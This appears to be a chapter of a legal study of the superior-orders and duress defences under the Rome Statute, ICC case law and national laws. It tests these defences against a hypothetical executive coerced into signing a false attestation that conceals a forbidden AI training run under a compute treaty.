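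A soldier plainly has a legal obligation to obey orders, and a civil servant usually has one too, within limits that vary by country. An executive of a private company normally has no superior in the government, but Article 33 also covers orders "of a Government", so a decree with legal force could be enough. A telephone call from the ministry probably would not be, even if the caller made threats.

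Article 33 requires that the person had a legal duty to obey orders of the government or superior in question. This wording suggests that a general duty to obey is enough, even if there was no duty to obey the particular order. Lawyers who dislike the defence sometimes argue that an order to commit an international crime is always unlawful, so nobody can have a legal duty to obey it. On that reading, the condition could never be met and the article would be pointless.

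**The accused must not have known that the order was unlawful.** This depends on what they actually believed. An official who suspected something was wrong and chose not to ask could argue that suspicion is not knowledge, although the judges might infer from the circumstances that she knew.

The defence requires that the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order is manifestly unlawful if an ordinary person receiving it would see that it was illegal, so someone who honestly failed to notice still loses the defence. The District Court of Jerusalem, which tried Adolf Eichmann, described such unlawfulness as flying like a black flag above the order.

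Under paragraph 2 of the article, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so the defence is mainly useful against charges of war crimes.

Ceccaroni (2026), in *Guilty of Obedience*, argues that the excuse makes sense where subordinates lack the powers of verification and control needed to see that an order is criminal. This is her reason for treating war crimes differently from genocide and crimes against humanity. The law permits some violence in war, and some war crimes depend on technical rules that a subordinate cannot easily apply. One offence covers the use of poisonous gases and "similar devices", and a soldier can hardly be expected to know which devices count as similar. Another offence is attacking civilian buildings, but commanders decide what counts as a military target and hold the relevant information. Genocide and crimes against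 humanity take place amid large-scale violence against civilians, which should at least make the subordinate doubt the order.

Ceccaroni admits that the line is sometimes unfair. She mentions enforced disappearance, a crime against humanity that an official can commit by refusing to give information. The refusal may look like a minor breach of official duty, but paragraph 2 would deny that official the defence. This is one of the Rome Statute crimes closest to signing a false form.

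### The bargain at Rome

Article 33 has two paragraphs that fit together badly because two groups of states wanted incompatible rules. Fin-Jasper Langmack, a lawyer at the German Foreign Office, describes the negotiations in Articles of War's *Superior Orders*. One group favoured absolute liability, under which an order never in itself excuses an international crime, though duress or mistake may. The other, led by the United States, favoured conditional liability, under which an order can excuse a subordinate who had to obey it and had no good reason to think it unlawful. Its members argued that armies depend on prompt obedience and that the law should not make a soldier choose between two legal duties when he cannot tell whether the order is lawful.

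Paragraph 1 was a concession to supporters of the conditional liability approach, and paragraph 2 was a concession to their opponents. The opponents also got the default reversed. Garraway recalls that early drafts made superior orders a defence unless certain facts defeated it. Under the final text, they are no defence unless the three conditions hold. Langmack thinks the compromise only hides the contradiction, and that the United States and its allies were mainly worried about their own soldiers.

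Paola Gaeta, an Italian international lawyer, argued in 1999 that the compromise broke with customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. She thought custom had settled on the absolute liability approach, and that the negotiators had no good reason to depart from it for war crimes. They had just agreed on a closed and detailed list of those crimes. An order to commit any of them would be manifestly unlawful, she reasoned, so the exception could only encourage bad defences.

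Garraway replies that there was no settled custom to depart from. States rejected a Red Cross proposal on superior orders in 1949. In 1977 another text won a majority at a diplomatic conference but not the two-thirds it needed. He also doubts that Article 33 would have changed the result in any case decided under the strict Nuremberg wording. His example is Dražen Erdemović, a soldier who helped to execute prisoners from Srebrenica and was later tried by the Yugoslavia tribunal. The order was manifestly illegal and Erdemović knew it, so under Article 33 his only defence would still have been duress, which he pleaded.

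Ceccaroni's examples are a better answer to Gaeta's argument about the list, because a list can be closed and still contain vague offences. She also suggests that the two approaches were never very different. The Nuremberg judges could reject the plea outright because the crimes before them were so obvious that the defendants must have been aware of them. That reading of the cases seems right to me, and it also weakens Gaeta's evidence, since a court that hears only about massacres never has to decide how to treat an honest mistake.

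The choice between the approaches affects fewer people than one might expect from the argument. The table shows how each rule applies to someone who signs a false attestation under orders but without any threat, assuming the court's rule on orders covers the offence.

| Rule | Signer knew the order was unlawful | Signer had good reason to think it lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Superior alone answers (Oppenheim, 1906) | Not guilty | Not guilty |
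| Leipzig, 1921 | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter, 1945 | Guilty, perhaps with a lower sentence | Guilty, perhaps with a lower sentence, unless mistake is a separate defence |
| Principle IV, 1950 | Guilty | Guilty, unless mistake is a separate defence |
| Article 33(1), 1998 | Guilty | Not guilty, if there was a legal duty to obey |

Since 1921 none of these rules has protected a signer who knew that the order was unlawful. They differ only in how they treat a signer who made an honest mistake about the law, and even a court applying absolute liability may acquit that person on another ground.

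### The first ruling on Article 33

The International Criminal Court first discussed Article 33 in a judgment on 26 June 2024, when it convicted Al Hassan Ag Abdoul Aziz of war crimes and crimes against humanity in Timbuktu. Two armed groups, Ansar Dine and Al-Qaida in the Islamic Maghreb, controlled the city in 2012 and 2013, when the crimes took place, according to the court's *Judgment in the Al Hassan case* (2024). Armed Groups and International Law's *The Defences of Duress and Mistake of Law* (2025) explains that his lawyers pleaded both superior orders and duress, and that the three judges disagreed about duress.

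The judges discussed superior orders in three pages near the end of an 822-page judgment. They wrote that the defence had not substantiated the plea and that they could dismiss it for that reason alone. They still interpreted the article, and Langmack criticises two of their three conclusions.

Langmack agrees with the judges that a duty to obey need not come from a state. The judges did not say so directly, but they would have had no reason to discuss Article 33 for a member of an armed group if only states could create the duty. Ansar Dine ran Timbuktu as a government and punished disobedience severely. Langmack observes that it makes no difference to the person receiving an order whether lawyers in The Hague recognise the law behind it. By the same reasoning, a signer could rely on a decree from a regime that had seized power and other countries refused to recognise.

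The judges' conclusion about helpers would matter much more to a signer. They read "committed" in Article 33 as covering only people who carry out the crime themselves, alone or with others. Under that reading, someone who assists or contributes to a crime cannot plead superior orders. A person who signs a false attestation to hide a training run would nearly always be charged with assisting, so the plea would fail before the court considered the three conditions.

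Langmack's objections are persuasive. The statute uses "commit" loosely in many other places. A judge can issue an arrest warrant, for example, if there are reasonable grounds to believe that someone "committed" a crime, and everyone accepts that this includes accomplices. Earlier drafts of Article 33 covered anyone who "acted" on orders, and the negotiators recorded no reason for changing the word. Denying helpers the defence is also perverse, since a helper far from the scene often knows less about the crime than the person who commits it. Langmack gives the example of an officer who organises supplies from a distant command centre. An official who signs a form about a data centre is in much the same position.

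Third, the judges held that when an act is both a war crime and a crime against humanity, an order to commit it is manifestly unlawful under both headings, so the accused loses the defence to the war crime too. This is logical, because the accused has to recognise only that the act is illegal, not which article it violates. Langmack answers that paragraph 2 was a diplomatic concession, not a finding about what people can recognise. Some crimes against humanity, such as severe deprivation of liberty in violation of international law, take a good deal of legal knowledge to identify. He adds that several states had insisted on keeping the defence for all war crimes. Prosecutors can now easily remove the defence by charging the same conduct under both headings where the evidence allows.

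It is uncertain how much weight later judges will give these remarks. They were unnecessary to the result, and the court's Appeals Chamber never reviewed them because both sides dropped their appeals in December 2024.

### Abd-Al-Rahman and the belief that an act was mandatory

The court's next major judgment does not seem to have developed the plea further. On 6 October 2025 it convicted Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a militia leader known as Ali Kushayb, on 27 counts arising from attacks in Darfur in 2003 and 2004. He has appealed. His lawyers mainly argued that the prosecution had the wrong man. As a fallback, their *Defence Final Brief* (2025) argued that a person who honestly believed such acts to be "lawful and mandatory" under Sudanese law lacked the knowledge needed for a conviction.

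This is close to a plea of superior orders, but the lawyers presented it as a mistake of law, possibly for tactical reasons. Paragraph 2 of Article 33 makes the superior orders defence nearly useless to a man charged with crimes against humanity, while the rule on mistake of law has no such exclusion. The lawyers could also cite the majority in Al Hassan, which had accepted that a mistake of law may be a defence if the crime requires the accused to know how the law classifies his conduct.

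The judges' reasoning on a related question does not help people who plead ignorance. Sudan had not joined the court, so the defence argued that Abd-Al-Rahman could not have foreseen a prosecution. The judges replied that Sudan's own laws already prohibited murder, torture, rape and pillage, and that a reasonable person in his position would have known these acts were criminal. Völkerrechtsblog's *Echoes of Darfur* (2025) objects that this assumes a commander knew the statutes in a region where government had largely collapsed. The objection would be weak for an AI executive, who has a legal department. A court that reasoned in the same way would ask whether the signer's own country punished false official statements, as most countries do.

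### Knowing that it is false, and knowing that it is unlawful

Article 33 matters only to signers who knew the attestation was false. That knowledge does not quite rule out the defence, because the test is whether they knew the order was unlawful, and a person can know a statement is false without knowing it is illegal to sign it.

Governments sometimes lie lawfully. They give intelligence officers false names and papers, and the laws of war allow an army to mislead its enemy about where its forces are. An official who has spent her career around such practices might sincerely think that a secrecy law permits a false figure in a treaty declaration, or even requires it. If the minister tells her that government lawyers have approved the wording, she has some reason to believe it.

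It is less clear which law the signer has to know about. A domestic decree could require the false attestation while the treaty forbids it. Article 33 refers only to an "unlawful" order, and an executive might truthfully say that she knew about the treaty but thought her own country's decree took precedence over it. A court applying international law would probably give the decree little weight, because Nuremberg Principle II already prevents people from relying on the absence of a penalty in national law. But she would be describing a real confusion about the law, which the lieutenants at Leipzig could not do.

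Ceccaroni's explanation of the defence suggests that judges might separate reliance on the government for facts from reliance on it for law. A soldier ordered to shell a building usually cannot find out what is inside, but an executive who signs for a data centre has the logs and very likely knows more about the chips than the minister does. She cannot claim to have relied on the government for the facts. She may have to trust it about the law, however, especially if the ministry cites a confidential annex and will not let her lawyers read it. The defence has some purpose in that situation.

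It is harder to predict whether an order to sign would be manifestly unlawful. Surveys of soldiers give a rough idea of what people recognise. Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso of the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American troops in June 2025. About four in five recognised some duty to refuse, while 9 percent said they would obey any order, 9 percent did not know and 2 percent had no comment. Asked for examples of orders to disobey, 26 percent mentioned harming civilians without prompting, the most common answer.

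Refusing an order in a questionnaire carries no risk, so the figures are better evidence that soldiers recognise unlawful orders than that they would refuse them. Armies also train soldiers in the subject, and the most common example involved violence, whereas a form that understates chip-hours looks like ordinary paperwork. Still, most adults know that they should not sign an official statement they know to be untrue, and the form could remind them. If the line above the signature warned that a false statement is a crime even when the government has ordered it, the signer could hardly claim afterwards that she did not know.

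For the crimes now in the Rome Statute, a plea of superior orders would almost never succeed. To convict a signer of assisting a war crime, the prosecution would have to prove that she meant to help it happen. A signer who meant to help a massacre can hardly claim that the order looked lawful, and one who did not know what the training run was for should be acquitted without needing a defence. Very few people fall between these two cases, and the Al Hassan judges would not count even them as having assisted the crime.

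A rule like Article 33 would have more effect if a treaty or a national legislature attached it to an offence of false attestation. The prosecution would then have to prove only that the signer knew the statement was false, and honest confusion about the law could lead to an acquittal. A deputy minister who had seen the logs, had a duty to obey and believed her minister's account of a secrecy law would have an arguable defence. She would not have one under a rule modelled on Principle IV, because she still had a choice.

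## When does a threat excuse, and how serious must it be?

In most legal systems, a threat of death or serious injury can fully excuse a false statement if the harm was imminent and the signer had no safe way out. Threats to someone's job, money or passport hardly ever lead to an acquittal, though they may reduce the sentence. A deputy minister who signs whatever her minister sends her cannot plead duress, because nobody threatened her. A compliance chief can plead it if he was told his brother might be killed within the week, but a court may ask whether he used that time to look for a safe way out.

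### Orders and threats

Defendants usually plead orders and duress together. Antonio Cassese, then president of the Yugoslavia tribunal, explains in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese* (1997) why courts should treat them separately. A superior can give an order without threatening anybody, and a subordinate must refuse such an order if it is manifestly illegal. If the superior repeats the order with a threat to life or limb, the subordinate can plead duress, and the order no longer matters legally. A threat can also come from somebody with no authority to give orders, such as a fellow soldier.

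Cassese concludes that a person who received a manifestly unlawful order can rely on duress only if he first refused and then gave in to a threat. An Italian police captain named Bernardi met this requirement during the Second World War. His superiors told him to arrange the execution of three captured partisans, and he refused. The government's representative in the district then threatened to have him shot and the partisans executed as well, and Bernardi gave in. A court in Turin sentenced him to 16 years in prison, but Italy's Court of Cassation quashed the sentence in 1947 because he had acted under duress.

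Refusing first would also give a signer useful evidence. An executive who wrote to the ministry that the chip-hours were wrong, and signed only after two men came to her house, can show when the threat began. But in a state where everyone knows that people who refuse are punished, refusing may itself be dangerous, and it would be harsh to require it.

Judges Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah disagreed with Cassese about much else, but they also treated superior orders and duress as separate pleas. IRMCT's *Duress*, a case-law digest from the UN body that took over the tribunal's work, quotes their opinion. They regarded an order as one fact that may help to show duress, and said that duress does not fail merely because nobody gave an order.

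### The Erdemović ruling

These opinions come from the case of a soldier named Dražen Erdemović. On 16 July 1995 his unit took part in shooting about 1,200 captured men and boys from Srebrenica at a farm near Pilica in Bosnia, and he killed about 70 himself. He told the tribunal that he had refused at first. The others answered that if he was sorry for the victims, he could line up with them and die too.

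Erdemović pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity, and the trial judges sentenced him to ten years in November 1996. His appeal raised the question of whether the threat could have acquitted him. According to the tribunal's press release, *Erdemovic Case* (ICTY, 1997), three of the five appeal judges held that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who has killed innocent people. But four of the five voted to send the case back because Erdemović had not understood the difference between the charges when he pleaded guilty. In 1998 he pleaded guilty to a war crime instead and received five years.

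McDonald and Vohrah, two of the three judges in the majority, found no settled international rule on the question. Civil-law countries such as Germany and Italy generally allow duress as a complete defence even to murder, while most common-law countries do not. The two judges therefore decided the question on policy grounds. They reasoned that if threats excused killing, a commander could free his men from punishment by threatening them, as gang leaders and terrorists could in peacetime. In their view, the laws of war exist to protect people who cannot protect themselves, and soldiers should know in advance that killing such people will lead to a conviction. They also argued that soldiers accept the risk of dying in their job, so courts can expect more resistance from them than from civilians. The judges added that a court can lower the sentence in a hard case, even to nothing.

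Haopei Li, the third judge in the majority, did find a rule in the cases after 1945. He thought the cases treated duress as a complete defence in general, but not to heinous crimes such as killing civilians or prisoners of war. Allowing the defence for such crimes would encourage subordinates to kill and help superiors who wanted the killing done.

Cassese dissented, and Ninian Stephen joined him on this point. Cassese argued that if international law contains no special rule for killing, the general rule on duress must apply, and judges may not fill the gap with policy at the expense of the accused. He took four conditions from the earlier cases:

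- the accused acted under an immediate threat of severe and irreparable harm to life or limb;
- there was no adequate way of averting that harm;
- the crime was not out of proportion to the threat;
- the accused had not voluntarily brought the situation about.

Cassese admitted that a killer will nearly always fail the test of proportion, because a judge can hardly weigh one life against another. He made an exception for cases where the victims would have died whatever the accused did. His example is a van driver who unknowingly takes prisoners to their execution. On arrival, the executioners tell him to shoot one prisoner or be shot himself, so that he will share the guilt and keep quiet. If he refuses, the prisoners die anyway and so does he. Cassese thought a lower sentence did not resolve this case, because a court that convicts the driver still declares that he should have chosen to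 die.

The van driver resembles a signer more closely than Erdemović does in some ways. A government that forces an executive to sign may also want to implicate her.

McDonald and Vohrah's argument about commanders also applies to governments. If a threat excuses the signer, a cheating government can protect her from foreign prosecutors by threatening her, and a willing signer might ask for a threatening letter to use later in her defence. A court would have to determine whether the threat was real, which is largely a question of evidence.

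### Why a false statement is different

The Erdemović ruling does not cover false attestation. McDonald and Vohrah deliberately limited it to soldiers who kill innocent people, and Li's exception covers only heinous crimes. None of the five judges ruled out acquittal for a less serious crime. Under Cassese's proportionality test, a false signature is also a lesser harm than the signer's death, unless the signature itself puts lives at risk.

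An English case comes close to the signer's situation. In 1971 the Court of Appeal heard the appeals of two teenage girls, Hudson and Taylor, who had lied as witnesses because a gang had threatened them with serious harm. Members of the gang were sitting in the courtroom. Lubaale (2025), in *The Defence of Duress*, writes that the trial judge had rejected their plea of duress because the girls could have gone to the police. The appeal judges accepted duress as a defence to perjury, which is at least as serious as lying to an inspector.

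The limit on killing could still matter if prosecutors charged the signer as an accomplice to deaths that the hidden training run helped cause. McDonald and Vohrah gave little weight to several earlier acquittals because those cases concerned complicity in murder, not murder itself. That suggests they saw a difference, but they did not say whether duress could excuse an accomplice. Cassese thought the distinction irrelevant to his own argument. The question should not arise at the International Criminal Court, because the Rome Statute's rule on duress contains no exception for killing.

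### The Rome Statute's rule

Under Article 31(1)(d) of the Rome Statute, the accused must have acted because of a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to themselves or another person. They must have acted necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat, and must not have intended to cause a greater harm than the one they sought to avoid. The threat may come from other people or from circumstances beyond the accused's control.

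The wording excludes much of what a government might do to an executive, such as dismissal, the seizure of a company or the loss of a passport, because none of these is bodily harm. A threat against a child or a brother counts as much as one against the signer.

The court first applied the rule to Dominic Ongwen, who rose to command one of the four brigades of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group from northern Uganda. The group had abducted him on his way to school when he was about nine. In February 2021 the court convicted him of 61 crimes, including murder, enslavement and forced pregnancy. It sentenced him to 25 years in prison, and the Appeals Chamber upheld the conviction in December 2022.

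Ongwen's lawyers said he had lived under a continuous threat of death since childhood. They argued that a threat to kill him at some later time should be enough, and that a permanently violent environment could itself be the threat. The appeal judges disagreed, holding that "imminent" and "continuing" describe the threatened harm. The defence therefore fails if the harm would not follow "sufficiently soon", which the judges did not define in hours or days.

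The lawyers also argued that genuine fear should be enough. The appeal judges answered that the threat must be real, and that a reasonable person in the same circumstances must also have feared serious harm. Only the requirement about intended harm depends on the accused's own state of mind, so an accused person who meant to prevent the greater harm does not have to show that they succeeded.

Ongwen's defence failed on the facts. According to The Elephant's *Dominic Ongwen LRA victim or perpetrator* (2021), the trial judges found that during the years covered by the charges he could disobey Joseph Kony, the group's leader, without risking death or serious injury. He often acted independently and contested Kony's orders. "He was not a puppet on a string", the judges wrote, as quoted in The Independent (Uganda). He had realistic chances to leave, as other commanders had done, but stayed and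 rose in rank.

The judges considered some evidence that seemed to help Ongwen, including Kony's executions of senior commanders and claims to spiritual powers. They also noted that Ongwen committed some of his crimes in private, which made it harder to attribute them to pressure from Kony. Because they found no threat, they did not examine whether Ongwen's acts were necessary, reasonable or proportionate. The Appeals Chamber accepted that his childhood might matter to the sentence.

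Similar evidence could defeat an executive's plea. If her emails show that she had argued with the ministry before and kept her post, prosecutors would say she knew she could refuse. A bonus or promotion after signing would also hurt her case, as would business trips abroad from which she chose to return. A signer who was really in danger may have taken the promotion because declining it would have looked disloyal, but she would have to persuade the judges of that.

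### How soon must the harm come?

The court returned to duress in 2024, in the trial of Al Hassan, who was commissioner of the Islamic police in Timbuktu while armed groups controlled the city. His lawyers argued that the risk only had to exist and affect his mind at the time he acted. Judges Tomoko Akane and Kimberly Prost followed the Ongwen judgments and rejected the plea. They wrote that an abstract danger is not enough, nor is a raised probability of danger, "even if continuously present".

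The two judges also found that the groups punished dissent with imprisonment or expulsion, not death. Al Hassan's lawyers said that leaving would have been difficult and expensive, and that he would have been called a traitor or forced into exile. As Armed Groups and International Law reports, the judges thought that none of this amounted to a threat of imminent death or serious bodily harm. By the same reasoning, an executive would not be excused if she said she could not resign because the ministry would freeze her accounts and cancel her passport.

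The third judge, Antoine Kesia-Mbe Mindua, would have acquitted Al Hassan. According to Opinio Juris' *Al Hassan* (2024), he found the duress in the pressure on Al Hassan to join. Mindua thought the appeal judges in Ongwen had read the defence so narrowly that they risked making it meaningless. He argued that a threat could be imminent even if no one would carry it out at once, and that it could consist of a lasting general state of emergency, provided it was objectively real. He believed that Al Hassan and his family had lived under a threat that could have materialised at any time. He also wanted judges to consider how the accused had perceived the threat, since people act on what they perceive.

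Mindua's opinion changed part of the result even though neither colleague shared his view of duress. Akane thought the prosecution had not proved the required elements of certain crimes, and her votes combined with his produced acquittals on several charges, including rape and sexual slavery. Prost (2024), in *Separate and Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Kimberly Prost*, objected to these acquittals and found "not a scintilla of evidence" that anybody in the two groups had been compelled to take part in the violence. Al Hassan received ten years for the remaining crimes.

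The factual criticism of Mindua seems justified. Antonio Coco, writing for Armed Groups and International Law, points out that Mindua cited no concrete evidence of what would have happened to Al Hassan if he had left. Lubaale makes the same objection and adds that Mindua gave too little reason for departing from an appeal judgment. But Mindua's legal point about timing has better support than his use of it in that case.

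German courts, for example, recognise a continuing danger. In 2003 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a violent husband as a present danger to his wife even while he slept, because he might attack her at any time. The judges then asked whether she could have found help instead of killing him. Under this approach, courts consider separately how certain the harm was and whether the accused could have avoided it another way, whereas requiring the harm to be immediate tends to merge the two questions.

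Lubaale similarly proposes that the International Criminal Court treat the time between the threat and the harm as relevant but not decisive. She argues that courts require immediate harm because a person with time to spare should go to the police, and that this reason no longer applies when the police cannot help. The requirement to act reasonably would still exclude people who had a safe alternative. Several legal systems already don't strictly require the harm to be immediate, including the United States Model Penal Code, a draft criminal code from the American Law Institute that many states have used.

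She also cites the Canadian case of Marijana Ruzic, who smuggled heroin into Canada after a man in Belgrade threatened to harm her mother. Ruzic did not think the Belgrade police could protect them. In 2001 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld her acquittal and held that the statute's requirement that the threatened harm be immediate was unconstitutional. Later Canadian decisions require a connection in time between the threat and the act, no safe way to escape, a reasonable belief that the threat was real, and proportion between the harm threatened and the harm caused.

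Lubaale takes a position between Mindua and the Ongwen judges on how to judge the accused's fear. She would require the fear to be genuine, and reasonable for a person in the accused's position with the same history of trauma, isolation or indoctrination. She would also relax the test of proportion, so that an act could be reasonable even if it was not strictly the lesser evil.

Lubaale somewhat overstates how strict the International Criminal Court has been. She compares its phrase "sufficiently soon" with Uganda's criminal code, which requires a threat to kill or injure "instantly", and with New Zealand decisions that require harm "there and then". The court's wording is less strict than either. A threat to kill the compliance chief's brother within a week might well satisfy it, but a remark that people who embarrass the government tend to have accidents would not.

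Her main argument is still strong for false attestations. An executive threatened by her own government's security service cannot call the police, as a gang's victim usually can. If the treaty requires an attestation every 90 days, the government can also threaten her weeks before the deadline, and under a strict rule she would lose her defence because the threat came early.

### What kinds of threat do national laws accept?

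A national court is more likely than the International Criminal Court to try a signer for the false statement alone. In England, the House of Lords in *Hasan* (2005) disapproved of the lenient approach to timing in the case of the two girls who had lied in court. A defendant must reasonably expect the harm to follow immediately or almost immediately after a refusal. Otherwise, Lord Bingham said, the defendant should take evasive action, such as going to the police. The threat must be of death or serious injury, and the defendant's belief in it must be both genuine and reasonable. Once the defendant has produced some evidence of duress, prosecutors must disprove it.

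The Model Penal Code excuses a person who gave in to unlawful force, or a threat of it, against anyone, if a person of reasonable firmness in the same situation could not have resisted. It does not require the harm to be imminent. But the Code is only a model, and the federal courts that would hear a charge under section 1001, the false-statement law, generally require an immediate threat of death or serious injury instead. Since a 2006 Supreme Court decision, federal defendants have normally had to prove duress on the balance of probabilities.

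German law can excuse a signer who faces a present danger to life, limb or freedom that they could not otherwise avert. The danger may be to the signer, a relative or someone else close to them. Freedom means bodily freedom, so a threat of unlawful detention can count. A separate German rule covers threats to property and other interests, but only if the interest saved substantially outweighs the one harmed.

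The French criminal code excuses anyone who acted under a force or constraint they could not resist. It does not specify a kind of harm, and the defence is available even for murder. The courts limit the defence by asking whether an ordinary person could have resisted, regardless of the individual's circumstances, so an executive could not rely on being unusually timid.

Chinese and Russian law list a wider range of threatened interests, but a threat often leads only to a lighter sentence. Under Article 28 of China's Criminal Law, a person coerced into joining a crime receives a reduced punishment or none, but still has a conviction. Article 21 allows acquittal for an emergency act done to protect a person, property or other rights from a present danger, if the act did not cause excessive harm.

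Under Russia's criminal code, people are not guilty if physical force left them unable to control their actions. Courts assess threats under the rules on extreme necessity, which cover any lawful interest, but the person must have had no other way to remove the danger and must have caused less harm than they prevented. Dependence on an employer can lower the sentence, so a Russian signer who feared dismissal could at least plead this in mitigation.

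The table applies these rules to threats an executive might face, assuming she had no safe way out. Courts have decided few similar cases, so several entries are predictions.

| Threat | Rome Statute | Model Penal Code | England | Germany | France | China and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | No | No | No | No | Very unlikely | Probably a lower sentence at most |
| Financial ruin | No | No | No | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Acquittal possible in theory |
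| Loss of passport | No | No | No | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Probably a lower sentence at most |
| Lawful imprisonment | No | No | No | No | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| Death or serious injury | Yes, if soon enough | Yes | Yes, if almost immediate | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the lie did less harm; otherwise perhaps a lower sentence |
| The same harm to close family | Yes, if soon enough | Yes | Yes, if almost immediate | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the lie did less harm; otherwise perhaps a lower sentence |

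The entry on lawful imprisonment is hard to apply when courts disagree about what is lawful. A government can decree five years in prison for refusing to sign, and its own courts would then regard the sentence as lawful. A foreign court could find that imprisoning someone for refusing to deceive a treaty body is unlawful force, which would help the signer under the Model Penal Code and perhaps in Germany. In England and at the International Criminal Court, she would still need to show a risk of death or serious injury. She might do so if guards in that country's prisons routinely torture people.

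Combined threats are also common. A government might threaten an executive's job, then her company, then her son. In England, the threats to her job and company do not amount to duress, even together, but a court that accepts the threat to her son may also consider them when deciding whether she gave in to that threat.

Russia's requirement about the amount of harm, and similar limits elsewhere, could weaken the signer's defence in a serious case. If a false attestation concealed 8 million chip-hours of forbidden training, prosecutors could argue that the treaty existed to prevent a catastrophe, and weigh one person's life against a risk to a great many. The signer could answer that the government would have found somebody else to sign, just as the executioners in Cassese's example would have shot the prisoners without the driver. This answer is weaker if she was the only person with the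 records needed to make the lie convincing.

### When the signer is partly to blame for the threat

A person who caused the threat, or knowingly took the risk of it, may lose the defence because of what lawyers call prior fault. The Rome Statute does not mention prior fault, because the delegates could not agree on a definition and left the matter to the court. In Al Hassan, the majority based it on the words "circumstances beyond that person's control". They said Al Hassan had joined the armed groups as an adult who knew their goals for Timbuktu, so he could not rely on a danger he had willingly exposed himself to. The judges in Ongwen had not discussed prior fault, probably because Ongwen was a child when an armed group took him.

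Cassese traces the rule to cases after the Second World War. A German court refused to excuse a senior Nazi stormtrooper for attacks on synagogues in November 1938. The judges said that, as an old party member, he knew the party's methods and had to expect orders to commit such crimes. Cassese would apply the same reasoning to a person who discovers a unit's criminal purpose only after joining and then fails to leave. He wanted a new trial to establish what Erdemović had known about his unit.

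English judges have extended the rule beyond gang members. Since *Hasan* it has covered anyone who voluntarily associated with people engaged in crime and foresaw, or should have foreseen, a risk of threats of violence. The defendant need not have foreseen what crime the threats would be used to make them commit. Lubaale wants the International Criminal Court to adopt this test. The Model Penal Code is somewhat more lenient and normally denies the defence only to people who were reckless about the risk.

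An ordinary executive is not at fault for working in a country with a violent government. If she were, nearly every official and manager in a dictatorship would lose the defence. She is more likely to be at fault if she knowingly joins a project to build a secret training cluster in breach of the treaty, especially if the security service runs it. Under the English test, a prosecutor would argue that anyone who joins a security service in a secret crime should expect threats if she tries to stop.

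Prior fault is more likely when attestations are repeated. An executive might sign the first false one for a bonus, then try to refuse the second, and the ministry might then threaten her family. She signed only the second under duress, but a court could reasonably convict her for both because her first signature gave the ministry leverage over her. If she had believed the first attestation was true when she signed it and learned about the hidden run later, the case for prior fault would be much weaker.

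### Escaping and reporting

A signer who could have avoided the threat safely will normally lose the defence, even without prior fault. The rules differ mainly in how hard she must try to avoid it. The judges in Ongwen said an accused person need not take every conceivable step. English courts expect a person to go to the police if there is time, and Dutch law excludes the defence if there was a way out. Lubaale would count only help that was realistically available. If the police work for the people making the threat, complaining to them may put the signer in more danger.

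An executive could escape a threat by leaving the country, but she may have to leave behind the person under threat. The compliance chief, for example, cannot save his brother by leaving. By contrast, an executive who attends a conference abroad with her family, then flies home and signs another attestation a month later, would struggle to say that she had no choice. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. If that offer was real and the signer could reach it, a court would expect her to use it, so duress would be harder to establish.

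Her conduct after signing matters as evidence. Cassese suggests asking whether the accused confessed and reported the crime to the authorities at the earliest opportunity, because silence may suggest that he agreed with it. In 1946 a British court tried Gustav Jepsen, a Danish guard who had shot six concentration camp prisoners during a transport by train. His sworn statement before the trial mentioned no threat. At the trial he said that an officer had threatened to shoot him on the spot, and after his conviction he added that the officer had held a pistol to his chest and counted to three. The court had enough doubt to sentence him to life imprisonment instead of death.

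A signer can avoid Jepsen's problem by making a record early. She could leave a dated account with a lawyer abroad or tell an inspector once her family is safe. If she waited until the government had fallen and a prosecutor had found the attestation, even a true account would sound self-serving. But a signer whose brother is still in custody has a good reason to stay silent, and a fair court would count her delay only from the time he was out of danger.

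### What happened to Germans who refused

Defendants often say that refusal would have meant certain death. Many Germans tried for Nazi massacres made this claim, and researchers later checked it. Herbert Jäger, a German criminologist, examined about a hundred cases of refusal in a book published in 1967. He found no proven case in which a person had been killed or physically harmed for refusing to take part. David Kitterman, an American historian, collected 85 cases in 1988 and also found no executions. More than half of the people in his cases suffered no penalty. Others were reprimanded, lost a promotion or had to transfer to another unit, sometimes at the front, and one police officer was imprisoned in Buchenwald.

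The courts had seen signs of this earlier. In 1947 a British court in Hamburg tried 18 men for their part in killing 50 Allied airmen who had escaped from the prison camp Stalag Luft III. Some said the SS would have executed them and punished their families if they had disobeyed. The prosecutor asked the defence for an example of this happening, and the defence had none. Cassese, whose legal argument relied heavily on German acquittals, conceded in a footnote that the facts behind most of them were in serious doubt.

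According to Erdemović's own account, later on the day of the shootings at the farm, he and a few others refused to go and kill about 500 more prisoners in a public hall nearby. Other soldiers killed them instead, and nobody shot the men who had refused. The earlier threat may still have been real, because the commander may have needed him less by then. Since the danger of refusing can change within a day, courts have to examine each act separately.

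The studies are limited because Jäger and Kitterman relied largely on post-war investigations, where a man shot on the spot for refusing might have left little trace. The records may also contain more people who sensed they could refuse safely than people who were right to be afraid. But defence lawyers had good reason to look for executed refusers for decades, and their failure to find a clear case is strong evidence that such executions were at least very rare.

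A defendant may also have sincerely believed in a danger that did not exist. In 1954, the Dortmund court excused 18 of the 19 defendants tried over a German police company's shooting of 110 Jews from the Warsaw ghetto in 1942. It found that the company's commanders had made the men watch the execution of two policemen from the unit they had replaced, and had taken some of the men to a special court's hearings to frighten them. Men with that experience might reasonably expect to be killed for refusing, even if others who refused elsewhere had survived. Under the Ongwen test, their belief would help them only if a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have shared it.

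A threat against a signer may also be less credible than it sounds because the government needs the signer's cooperation. The German judges at Leipzig made this point in 1921 about the lieutenants from the submarine that sank the Llandovery Castle. The judges reasoned that the commander wanted to hide the sinking and would have had to give up the plan if his officers had refused, because he could not keep the secret without them. Similarly, if a government with a secret training run kills the executive whose name the inspectors expect to see on the attestation, it may attract the attention it is trying to avoid. Hurting a relative in private is much less risky, so a court has more reason to believe a threat against the compliance chief's brother than one against the compliance chief.

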